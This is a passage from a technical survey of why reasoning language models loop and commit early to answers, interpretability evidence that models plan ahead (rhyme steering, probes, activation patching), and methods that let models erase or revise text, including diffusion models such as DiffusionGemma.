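This kind of training has the model write many chains for a question with a known answer, and makes the ones that end correctly more likely. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as roughly equivalent to sampling several chains and training on the correct ones.

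Suppose 20% of a model's chains include a second check, and 60% of the chains with a check end correctly, compared with 40% of the rest. Then 27% of the correct chains include a check. If the model learns to write chains like the correct ones, the share with a check rises from 20% to 27%, without anyone having to mark a step as wrong. After five such rounds the share is about 65%, as long as the two success rates stay the same.

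*VERS* (2026) measured how much accuracy a reasoning model gains by thinking further after its answer has settled. The model thought about each of 387 questions until its answer settled, which took a median of about 540 tokens, and the experiment then continued from exactly that text in different ways. When the model kept thinking, it wrote about 2,400 more tokens and reached 53.2% accuracy. When it had to stop and answer, it reached 49.4%. The gain was 3.9 points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3), and 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. Unlike in the tests by Huang's team, continued review improved accuracy without outside feedback.

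Most of the extra text does not change the answer, however. *Concise-9B* (2026) tested how early a nine-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, reaches its final answer by interrupting its thinking at intervals and forcing it to answer. In 83–88% of chains, the forced answer stopped changing before the thinking ended, and in half of all chains it stopped changing within the first 36% of the thinking. Some of these early answers were wrong, and further thinking did not correct them.

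### Wrong text that stays in the context

A reasoning model cannot erase tokens, so it corrects itself by adding text, and the wrong passage stays in its context. Researchers measure the effect of such passages by planting an error at the start of a chain of thought and letting the model continue.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took a model's correct solutions to competition problems, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest of each solution as the first step of a new chain. In another version, they also changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. This change reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

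The comparison exaggerates the harm, because the unaltered version gave the models a nearly complete correct solution, and part of the gap comes from losing that help. Qwen3-8B wrote roughly 8,000 tokens per problem and kept about half of its accuracy, while the distilled model wrote about 1,000 and kept less than a third. The team also built a separate test from faulty first steps, where the performance of eight open reasoning models fell by at most 11.4%, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of error.

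A model may recognise a bad passage and still fail to recover from it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with four kinds of passage: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question. When asked whether a passage was helpful, most models were good at recognising the first three kinds as unhelpful but often accepted wrong solutions.

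Yang and colleagues then put the same passages at the start of the models' own chains of thought. Accuracy fell for all four kinds, even though the models could identify three of them. For example, after a passage about photosynthesis, a model asked to solve a polynomial might keep writing about photosynthesis. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue a short unrelated passage. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions raised accuracy considerably, but it stayed well below the models' accuracy from scratch.

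False information in the prompt has a similar effect. In *PHRBench* (2026), 18 models were on average 7.7 points less accurate with a false statement in the prompt than with a true one. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. But its responses averaged about 45 tokens, so this result is weak evidence about recovery in a long written chain.

Pipis and colleagues compared how well a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, and QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning chains it had learned from, recover from a mistake. The problem was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The small model made a mistake that implied a last digit of 0, which the problem does not allow. The team cut its chain at that point and had each model continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. QwQ-32B corrected the mistake in all 50 continuations, and the small model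 corrected it in 19.

The team also cut the chain at a later point, where the small model was repeating the same few sums. When QwQ-32B continued from there, always taking the most probable token, it fell into the same loop in all five attempts. At temperature 0.7, it made progress in 34 of 50 attempts. The confused text may have misled QwQ-32B, but the later point also involved a different part of the problem, which may have been harder.

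### Why reasoning models loop

Loops like this are common enough that most providers recommend running reasoning models above a certain temperature. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. This strict rule avoids false alarms. A looser rule, requiring only 10 repetitions of a 10-token sequence, flagged 49% of QwQ-32B's responses, mostly because the model had reused a mathematical expression.

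They tested open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. At temperature zero, every model looped:

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B (student) | 30% |
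| OpenThinker3-7B (student) | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of both OpenThinker3 models) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with added reinforcement learning | 45% |

Harder problems usually led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

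A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. They used small transformers to show two ways such errors cause loops.

#### Risk aversion

Suppose a teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and returns to earlier steps with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to imitate, but the student may be unable to tell the right next step from four wrong ones. It then minimizes its next-token training loss by dividing the 0.7 evenly, giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back still has probability 0.3, so a student that always takes the most probable token never moves forward. More generally, if the teacher goes back with probability p and the student confuses n possible next steps, the student loops when (1 − p)/n < p.

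To test this, the team trained transformers on a version of the star graph in which the path sometimes jumps back to a start node placed before the root. With five spokes and temperature zero, the network reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a spoke at random. On shorter spokes, where the right choice is easier to learn, it hardly looped.

Real reasoning chains show a similar pattern. On a problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the start of the loop with QwQ-32B and 50 with the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, all at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's.

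#### Errors that repeat

Loops can also arise when no part of the task is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the teacher picks one of the five spokes at random, follows it to the end, and returns to try again if it was wrong. The trained network learned nearly equal probabilities for the spokes, but some were slightly higher, usually the same ones each time it returned to the root. At temperature zero, it therefore kept trying the same spokes and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

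The network's second choice also stayed the same in 60% of successive visits, even though the network never followed it at temperature zero, so copying earlier moves does not fully explain the repetition. When the team changed the training examples to favour untried spokes, the network stopped repeating itself and always reached the goal.

Once a loop has started, it can strengthen itself. In real chains, the model's confidence in the next token rose towards 100% as the text repeated. The small networks learned the same behaviour when one training example in a thousand was a loop.

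#### Why temperature is a stopgap

At a higher temperature, a model sometimes draws a less probable token and leaves the loop. This is enough when the learned probabilities are almost right. At positive temperatures, the network with slight preferences reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 its paths were no longer than the teacher's.

Raising the temperature does not correct a model's mistaken probabilities where the right step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues trained one network on examples that included some wrong turns, so that it could learn to try other spokes. At temperature 1, it reached the goal 72% of the time, against nearly 100% for a perfect learner, and its paths were 2.7 times as long. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer chains than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, even though they had largely stopped looping. Pipis and colleagues suggest adding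 short hints to the teacher's training chains at the points the student finds hard.

All these results for small networks come from retrained versions. Taehyun Kim had pointed out that the original networks did not ignore the filler tokens used to pad short examples. Retraining changed some details but not the main conclusions, and the error did not affect the tests on large models.

### Decoding or imperfect learning

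Token-by-token generation alone does not explain the loops. QwQ-32B and its students all generate text this way, yet at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most probable token, one student looped more than seven times as often as its teacher. The same student hardly looped at high temperatures, so the sampling procedure matters too. Imperfect learning makes a loop likely, and sampling at temperature zero makes it hard to escape.

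The planted-error tests are harder to interpret, because a model may continue badly from text that it would never have written itself. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that whether the ability to delete text would help depends on the kind of error. Models could usually tell that an unrelated passage was useless but followed it anyway, so being able to delete it might restore much of the lost accuracy. They often failed to identify a wrong solution, and deletion would not help with those errors unless models became better at recognizing them.

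Early commitment also occurs in models that do not write from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that diffusion language models can fix a final answer while the reasoning above it is still unresolved. In a controlled test where the answer had a set position, leaving that position open for longer raised the accuracy of all three models.

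## Evidence of planning inside the network

A language model that writes one token at a time can still plan further ahead. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token is probably "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the noun that follows. If that noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with 0.2, the correct probability of "an" is 0.8. A network that ignores the coming noun will usually get this probability wrong, so next-token training rewards looking ahead wherever a later word affects an earlier one. To find out whether networks learn to do this, researchers have to examine their internal workings.

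### Reading a state and changing it

Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's internal state. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from that state, such as the word the network will write eight tokens later. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about that word, but the network may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's later tokens, although counting in twos takes no planning.

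A probe's answer may also come from traces of the prompt, so the probe needs to be compared with a predictor that sees only the text. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to look for traces of routes a model could have taken but did not choose. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of paired test cases, while a predictor given only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. This does not prove that the network lacked the information, since a more sensitive probe might have found it.

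In an intervention, researchers change part of the network's internal state during a forward pass and check whether the text changes. They can suppress that part, push it in a chosen direction (steering), or replace it with the corresponding state from a different prompt (activation patching). If the text changes as predicted, the network probably uses that part. However, a strong push may create a state that would never arise in normal use, so the output may be nonsense or may reflect the push more than the network's usual method.

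### Rabbit and habit

The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

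To trace the computation, the researchers approximated the network with 30 million "features", many of which are active for one recognisable concept, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had then activated the features for the two candidate words.

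When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, because the "rabbit" features had helped produce the comparison that begins with "like". The team also made the line end in "green", which does not rhyme, by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activating a feature for "green". This worked only at the line break.

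In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it normally wrote about a peaceful night. With "rabbit" injected, it instead wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which leads naturally to the new ending.

This evidence refutes the strongest form of the "no lookahead" claim, that a model must choose each word without regard to later ones, but it does not show how often models plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model did not always plan. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases.

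Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words, and steered Opus 4.6 in the direction corresponding to the edit. It then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

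### Steering 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested rhyming in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the internal states at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and subtracted this average from the average for another rhyme, such as "pain". They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the state at a single token at the end of a new first line.

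With this steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. One first line ended in "reddish brick", and the unsteered second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", the model favoured the ending "sun and rain", so the change began before the rhyming word.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second line prepares for its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. All the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, although the remaining text had no line to rhyme with. When the second line had been written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines. The effects were weaker in small models and stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning,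 which is further training to follow requests.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about preparation in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal state causes a later word, from backward planning, in which that state also shapes the words leading up to the later word. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models with about 40% accuracy, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the lines written under steering did not make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original lines did.

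The disagreement may come from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view and left the steering on while the model supplied the last word, so the model could find the new rhyme even if the rest of the second line hadn't prepared for it. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, which makes their test more sensitive to weak preparation.

### Where a plan can be read and where it acts

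Steering at the end of the first line is ambiguous evidence of planning, because it usually works at the rhyme word itself and may only make the network treat "brick" as a word that rhymes with "pain". The network could then look back at that word whenever it needed a rhyme, without having chosen an ending in advance. A plan stored at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound of its own.

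Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the first word after it. They then patched in states from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme. Each figure below comes from 100 completions, with the states of all layers replaced at one position.

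| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore had information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. When the team patched one layer of Gemma at a time, the rhyme word's influence fell sharply around layer 30, while the line break's influence rose to a peak of 63%. Five attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of this peak. These estimates are rough because the 100 completions came from only five pairs of prompts.

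Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a marked effect in Gemma-3-27B, as well as in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the second line. They attended to the end of the first line throughout, but usually affected word choice only near the end of the second. Size alone does not explain where a model stores its plan, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than either Gemma model.

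### Planning and improvising in the same model

A single model may also plan on one problem and improvise on the next. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as planning only if it points towards a specific later token. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next token and at least one other token before the later one, and remove the later one from the text. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only just before the later token appears.

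Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found no planning, since the features that promoted "habit" became important only at the last step, when cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select it. The model produced a valid rhyme without the mechanism found in Claude, so a good couplet alone is not evidence of planning.

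The team then examined 60 short programming tasks that the same model solved correctly. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second item. Python counts from zero, so the second item has index 1, which the model wrote eight tokens after a comma. A feature for "1" was already active when the model chose the comma. When the team suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

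The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It could plan, but it sometimes planned for the wrong token. On a task about tetrahedral numbers, the correct formula contains (n + 2). The base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and the minus sign led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign feature restored the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes the model better at choosing between plans that the base model can already form.

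### How planning grows with size

Hanna and Ameisen used the choice between "a" and "an" to study shorter plans. All the Qwen-3 models usually got "a" right, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did so by always choosing it. The 14-billion-parameter model also got "an" right more than 80% of the time.

In that model, features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article and raised the probability of "an". Suppressing them made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly chosen "a", including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, multiplying the activity of such features by five made "an" much more likely. The mid-sized models therefore had part of the mechanism but did not use it reliably.

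One objection is that "an accountant" may be a fixed phrase, which a network can produce as a unit without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found the same mechanism in sentences about how many dogs are left, where the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number. "Is 1 dog" is much less likely to be a stored phrase. Some smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they failed at planning rather than arithmetic.

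*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) adds probing evidence that when a model chooses between articles such as "a" and "an", its internal state already contains a prediction of the following word.

### How far ahead models look

All these plans are short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on token frequency. But Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found longer lookahead on some tasks in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which measured how much information a model's states share with its later computations. The states held information about tokens well beyond the next one on tasks that require a longer view, whereas the information was concentrated near the next token on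 tasks governed by local grammar. The states also held information about correct continuations that the model did not write. These are average measurements without interventions, so they do not establish that the models used the information.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested for planning over a longer distance by having four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. They divided the stories into events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. Probes could predict the type of event at least four events ahead better than a guess based on how common each type was. But the next event was the only one for which they also beat predictors that used just the text so far. For later events, the probes may have picked up only what a reader could infer from the story.

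Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the direction that predicted a change in a relationship. At higher strengths, steering raised or lowered the share of these events as intended, with some loss of quality. The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, although probes could predict its next event at least as well as OLMo's. Because the steering acted at every token, the OLMo result shows that the direction influences a story's content, but not that the model had planned a particular event.

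Models plan least far ahead when an answer requires many dependent steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models' internal states for the final answer throughout their chains of thought on 12 kinds of task. On a parity task, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, the rate for guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, early states held a rough signal of the answer. The parity result agrees with the theory that written steps perform computation that a single pass cannot, and is evidence against the idea that a chain of thought merely writes out a solution the network has already found.

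Training may explain part of the short planning range. As with the star graph, teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even if the network failed to plan for it, so the failure adds little to the loss. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own poor choices.

### Plans and tokens already written

A plan inside the network can influence only the tokens still to come. Suppose a model's internal state favors "accountant" as an upcoming word, but sampling draws "a" instead of "an". The next forward pass can switch to "bookkeeper" or continue with "qualified accountant", but it cannot change the article. The internal states at earlier tokens are also fixed, because each depends only on the text up to that point. Later passes can override an earlier plan only by computing new states.

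Lookahead therefore reduces the need for revision but does not replace it. It can prevent an error that the network can foresee within one pass, such as a wrong article or a line with no possible rhyme. It helps much less with mistakes that become apparent only after many steps.

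## Models that can change what they have written

An autoregressive model that notices an earlier mistake can correct it only by adding text. It might reason better if it could overwrite the mistake. Some researchers have tested this by giving autoregressive models a way to erase or replace recent tokens, and others by building diffusion language models.

### Erasing tokens

The smallest change to token-by-token generation is to add a token that deletes the one before it. N-MARS, the system in *Non-Monotonic Autoregressive Sequence Model* (2026), learns to use such a token from examples made from its own mistakes. If the correct text is "7 × 8 = 56" and the model tends to write 54, the training example contains 54, then the erase token, then 56. The training objective skips the 54, so the model receives the mistake as input without becoming more likely to make it. Reinforcement learning then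 rewards corrections that work and penalizes those that fail.

Ye and colleagues also trained models on corrected mistakes, but their "go back" marker left the abandoned start in the text. Erasing such text could help when a model identifies a passage as useless but follows it anyway, as happened with the planted passages about unrelated questions, though the model must still detect when to erase.

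E³RL, the method in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, uses the model's uncertainty to decide which parts of an answer to rewrite. It measures uncertainty mainly by entropy, which rises as the model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.06 when two tokens share it 99 to 1, and 0.69 when they share it equally. E³RL divides an answer into segments of equal length and scores each one based on its average entropy, its highest entropy and any sudden changes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a program deletes the segment and the model writes a new one from the same starting point. The threshold depends on how uncertain the model was in other attempts at the same question. It also rises with each deletion, so a segment is eventually kept even if the model remains uncertain.

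The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters this way and compared them with models trained using four other kinds of reinforcement learning. On the 2026 AIME, the smaller model averaged 48.5% over 32 attempts per problem, compared with 44.5% for the best of the other methods. The larger model averaged 51.3%, compared with 50.8%.

The results were more mixed on Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. The larger model scored 80.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 66.7% for the best rival. It fell behind the best rival on the 2024 contest (76.7% against 83.3%) and the 2026 contest (73.3% against 76.7%). Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 2026 gap is a single problem. E³RL also changes how training assigns credit to each segment, so the scores do not isolate the effect of erasing.

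### Resampling the previous token

*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a model to reconsider a token after writing the next one. The model writes two tokens as usual. It then chooses the first again, given the text before it and the second token, and the second again, given the new first token. It can repeat this several times before moving on.

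To teach the model to look back, the team swapped a few neighbouring tokens in the training texts. For the text "the cat sat", the model might receive "the" and "sat" and have to predict "cat". An added signal indicates that the missing token belongs one place back. This is easier than predicting "cat" from "the" alone, and the training error was much lower.

Whether resampling helps depends on how the errors combine. Gat and colleagues compare a bound on the error of resampling with a bound on the error of ordinary sampling. The ratio of the two is

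$$\rho = \kappa \, \frac{\epsilon_{\text{back}} + \epsilon_{\text{second}}}{\epsilon_{\text{first}} + \epsilon_{\text{second}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{first}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{second}}$ are the errors in predicting the two tokens in order, and $\epsilon_{\text{back}}$ is the error in predicting the first token from the second. If the first two errors are 0.10 each and the third is 0.05, the fraction is 0.75, so the bound for resampling is lower as long as κ is below 1.33.

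The number κ is at least 1, and it grows when each resampled pair depends heavily on the previous one. Suppose the next two tokens should be either "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles". Given "Francisco", the model can only go back to "San", so resampling never reaches "Los Angeles". The method can therefore repair two tokens that don't fit together, but it can't correct a wrong pair whose tokens fit.

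The experiment was well controlled. Gat and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, then trained two copies of it on the same last 100 billion, one in the ordinary way and the other with swaps.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with swaps, no resampling | Training with swaps, best resampling setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (Python programs) | 25.6% | 27.4% | 28.6% |
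| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.2% | 35.5% | 37.5% |
| Java programs | 37.9% | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| C++ programs | 28.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| PHP programs | 28.5% | 26.1% | 26.7% |

The team summarizes the gain as about 10% relative to the baseline, or two to three points on most tests. Part of it comes from the training alone. On the 164 problems in HumanEval+, the model solved three more after training with swaps and another two with resampling. On school mathematics and Java, nearly all the gain came from resampling. The table somewhat overstates the gain because it reports each test's result with the number of resampling rounds that worked best.

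Reconsidering three tokens at a time worked no better in practice than two, so the method goes back only one token. That is enough to fix a word that clashes with the next one, but a wrong step in a proof usually becomes apparent only much later.

### How a diffusion language model writes

A diffusion language model learns to repair damaged text. In training, a program damages a random share t of the tokens in a real text, and the network predicts the originals. To generate text, the model starts from fully damaged text and repairs it over several passes. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual kinds of damage, only one of which trains a model to revise.

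In masked diffusion, the program replaces tokens with a blank. At t = 0.5, "she sells sea shells" might become "she _ sea _". Training reduces

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{blanks}} \log p(x_i \mid z_t)\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the damaged text, $x_i$ is the original token at position i, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts and amounts of damage. Dividing by t stops heavily damaged texts, which have more blanks to predict, from dominating the total.

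The model starts with a row of blanks. On each pass, the network predicts a token for every blank, and the sampler keeps a few predictions, usually the most confident. The process ends when no blanks remain.

The network predicts the tokens within one pass independently of each other, so they may not fit together. If "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely, each of the two positions has two options with a probability of 50% each. A sampler that fills both positions in the same pass writes "she sell" or "they sells" half of the time. An autoregressive model avoids this because it has already written the pronoun when it chooses the verb.

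Plain masked diffusion cannot correct "she sell". Training damages texts only by replacing tokens with blanks, so every visible token the network receives is correct. The network therefore never learns to detect a wrong one, and the sampler only fills blanks. The model can write tokens in any order, but each token it writes is as fixed as in an autoregressive model. One remedy is remasking, in which the sampler turns some filled positions back into blanks for the model to fill again.

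In uniform-state diffusion, the program replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so "she sells sea shells" might become "she sells lamp shells". Nothing marks "lamp" as wrong, so the network has to check every token, and it can change any of them on any pass. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models usually train faster and fit text better, while uniform-state models are better suited to correcting errors.

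Both kinds need a way to write text whose length isn't known in advance. Most models divide the text into blocks, write the blocks from left to right and use diffusion inside each one. LLaDA, an open model family trained from scratch, uses blocks of 32 tokens, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models use blocks of 16.

DiffusionGemma is a uniform-state model with blocks of 256 tokens. On each pass, the network gives probabilities for all 256 positions, and the sampler draws a token for each. It then accepts positions in order of certainty, starting with the lowest entropy, until their entropies add up to about 0.1. It fills the remaining positions with new random tokens. The next pass reassesses the whole block, including the accepted tokens. The process stops when the average entropy is very low and the most probable text has not changed since the previous pass, or after 48 passes. It takes about 12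 passes on average.

DiffusionGemma can revise the block it is writing, but it cannot change a finished block. Its answers to the 2026 AIME averaged about 6,400 tokens, or 25 blocks. If a mistake in the first block becomes apparent in the third, the model has to correct it by adding text, as Gemma 4 does.

### DiffusionGemma and its parent

DiffusionGemma can write either by diffusion or from left to right, so the two procedures can be compared on the same weights. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also gives scores for its parent model, Gemma 4, and for Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs. All the models below wrote a chain of thought before answering.

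| | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |
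| Average answer length, in tokens | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 | 3,882 |

The further training lowered the AIME score by 4.1 points, measured by comparing Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma when both write from left to right. With the same weights, DiffusionGemma scored another 15.1 points lower when it wrote by diffusion. On easy school problems, all the scores are nearly equal.

The ability to overwrite did not make up for the other disadvantages of the conversion, though several of these have little to do with overwriting. The network had most of its training as a left-to-right model, and the conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as the parent model's training. A reinforcement learning stage then trained the model to finish each block in few passes, which favoured speed over accuracy. This stage also shortened the model's answers by almost half, and Google's team acknowledges that this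 gives up some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

Without a chain of thought, the gap between the two procedures on the AIME shrinks to 6.7 points (50.8 by diffusion and 57.5 from left to right). On LiveCodeBench, diffusion scores slightly higher, 60.6 against 58.3. These diffusion answers averaged about 1,300 tokens on the AIME and 1,800 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 6,400 and 7,500 with a chain of thought, so a single block covers a larger share of each answer. This may be why revision inside a block helps more here, but the team did not test that explanation.

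Mercury 2 shows that diffusion models can score above 69.1. It beat Gemma 4 on the AIME and LiveCodeBench but trailed it by seven points on GPQA. Inception Labs has not published the model's size, and there is no left-to-right version to compare it with, so its scores do not show whether diffusion helped. Size alone does not determine the score, because LLaDA 2.1 Flash, an open diffusion model with 100 billion parameters, scored 80.0 on the AIME.

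Diffusion offers a different answer to LeCun's complaint that language models cannot pause. DiffusionGemma uses more passes on harder blocks before it makes any of their text final. With a chain of thought, it averaged about 9 passes per block on school mathematics, 15 on graduate-level science and 17 on competitive programming. Kuleshov and colleagues describe adding passes as a way to use more computation that is separate from writing a longer chain of thought.

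Using more computation in this way has limits. Before the reinforcement learning stage, DiffusionGemma kept improving up to 192 passes per block, but afterwards it gained little beyond 48. The earlier version often repeated the same tokens when limited to 48 passes, so the loops seen in reasoning models also occur in a model that can overwrite its own text.

DiffusionGemma's main benefit is speed. Its pass over 256 tokens takes 3.2 times as long as Gemma 4's pass for one token and yields about 20 finished tokens. A small drafting component, which guesses a few tokens for the main network to check, raises Gemma 4's speed from 204 to 303 tokens per second, but DiffusionGemma is still almost five times as fast for one user. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 starts to produce more text in total, because diffusion needs more computation per token.

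### How often DiffusionGemma changes its mind

A model that can revise its text may rarely do so. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted each token in 600 texts, including mathematics, code, facts, open-ended answers and structured data. The sampler later withdrew at least one accepted token in 380 of the texts. It made 4,524 withdrawals in total, with a median of two per text. Not all of these were corrections, since the model may put the same token back.

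Asaria and colleagues also measured whether the model accepted tokens from left to right, using a correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 when position makes no difference. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, facts and open-ended answers, and about zero for JSON, a data format with fixed brackets and labels. A process that accepted blocks of 16 tokens strictly in turn would have scored about 0.95 on most of these tasks. The model therefore tends to accept ordinary text from left to right, even though nothing in a block requires it, but does not do so when the structure of the output is known in advance.

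The model's confidence was a useful guide to errors in school mathematics but not in factual questions, the two subjects the team compared. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect text, the model had been more confident in the correct one about 75% of the time for mathematics, but only 47% of the time for factual questions, which is no better than chance. A method that revises wherever the model is uncertain, as E³RL does, may therefore find mistakes in calculations but miss false facts.

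### What the order of writing is worth

Most open diffusion models use masks and never change a position once it is filled. Researchers can't use them to test whether revision helps, but can test whether a model benefits from freely choosing the order in which it writes.

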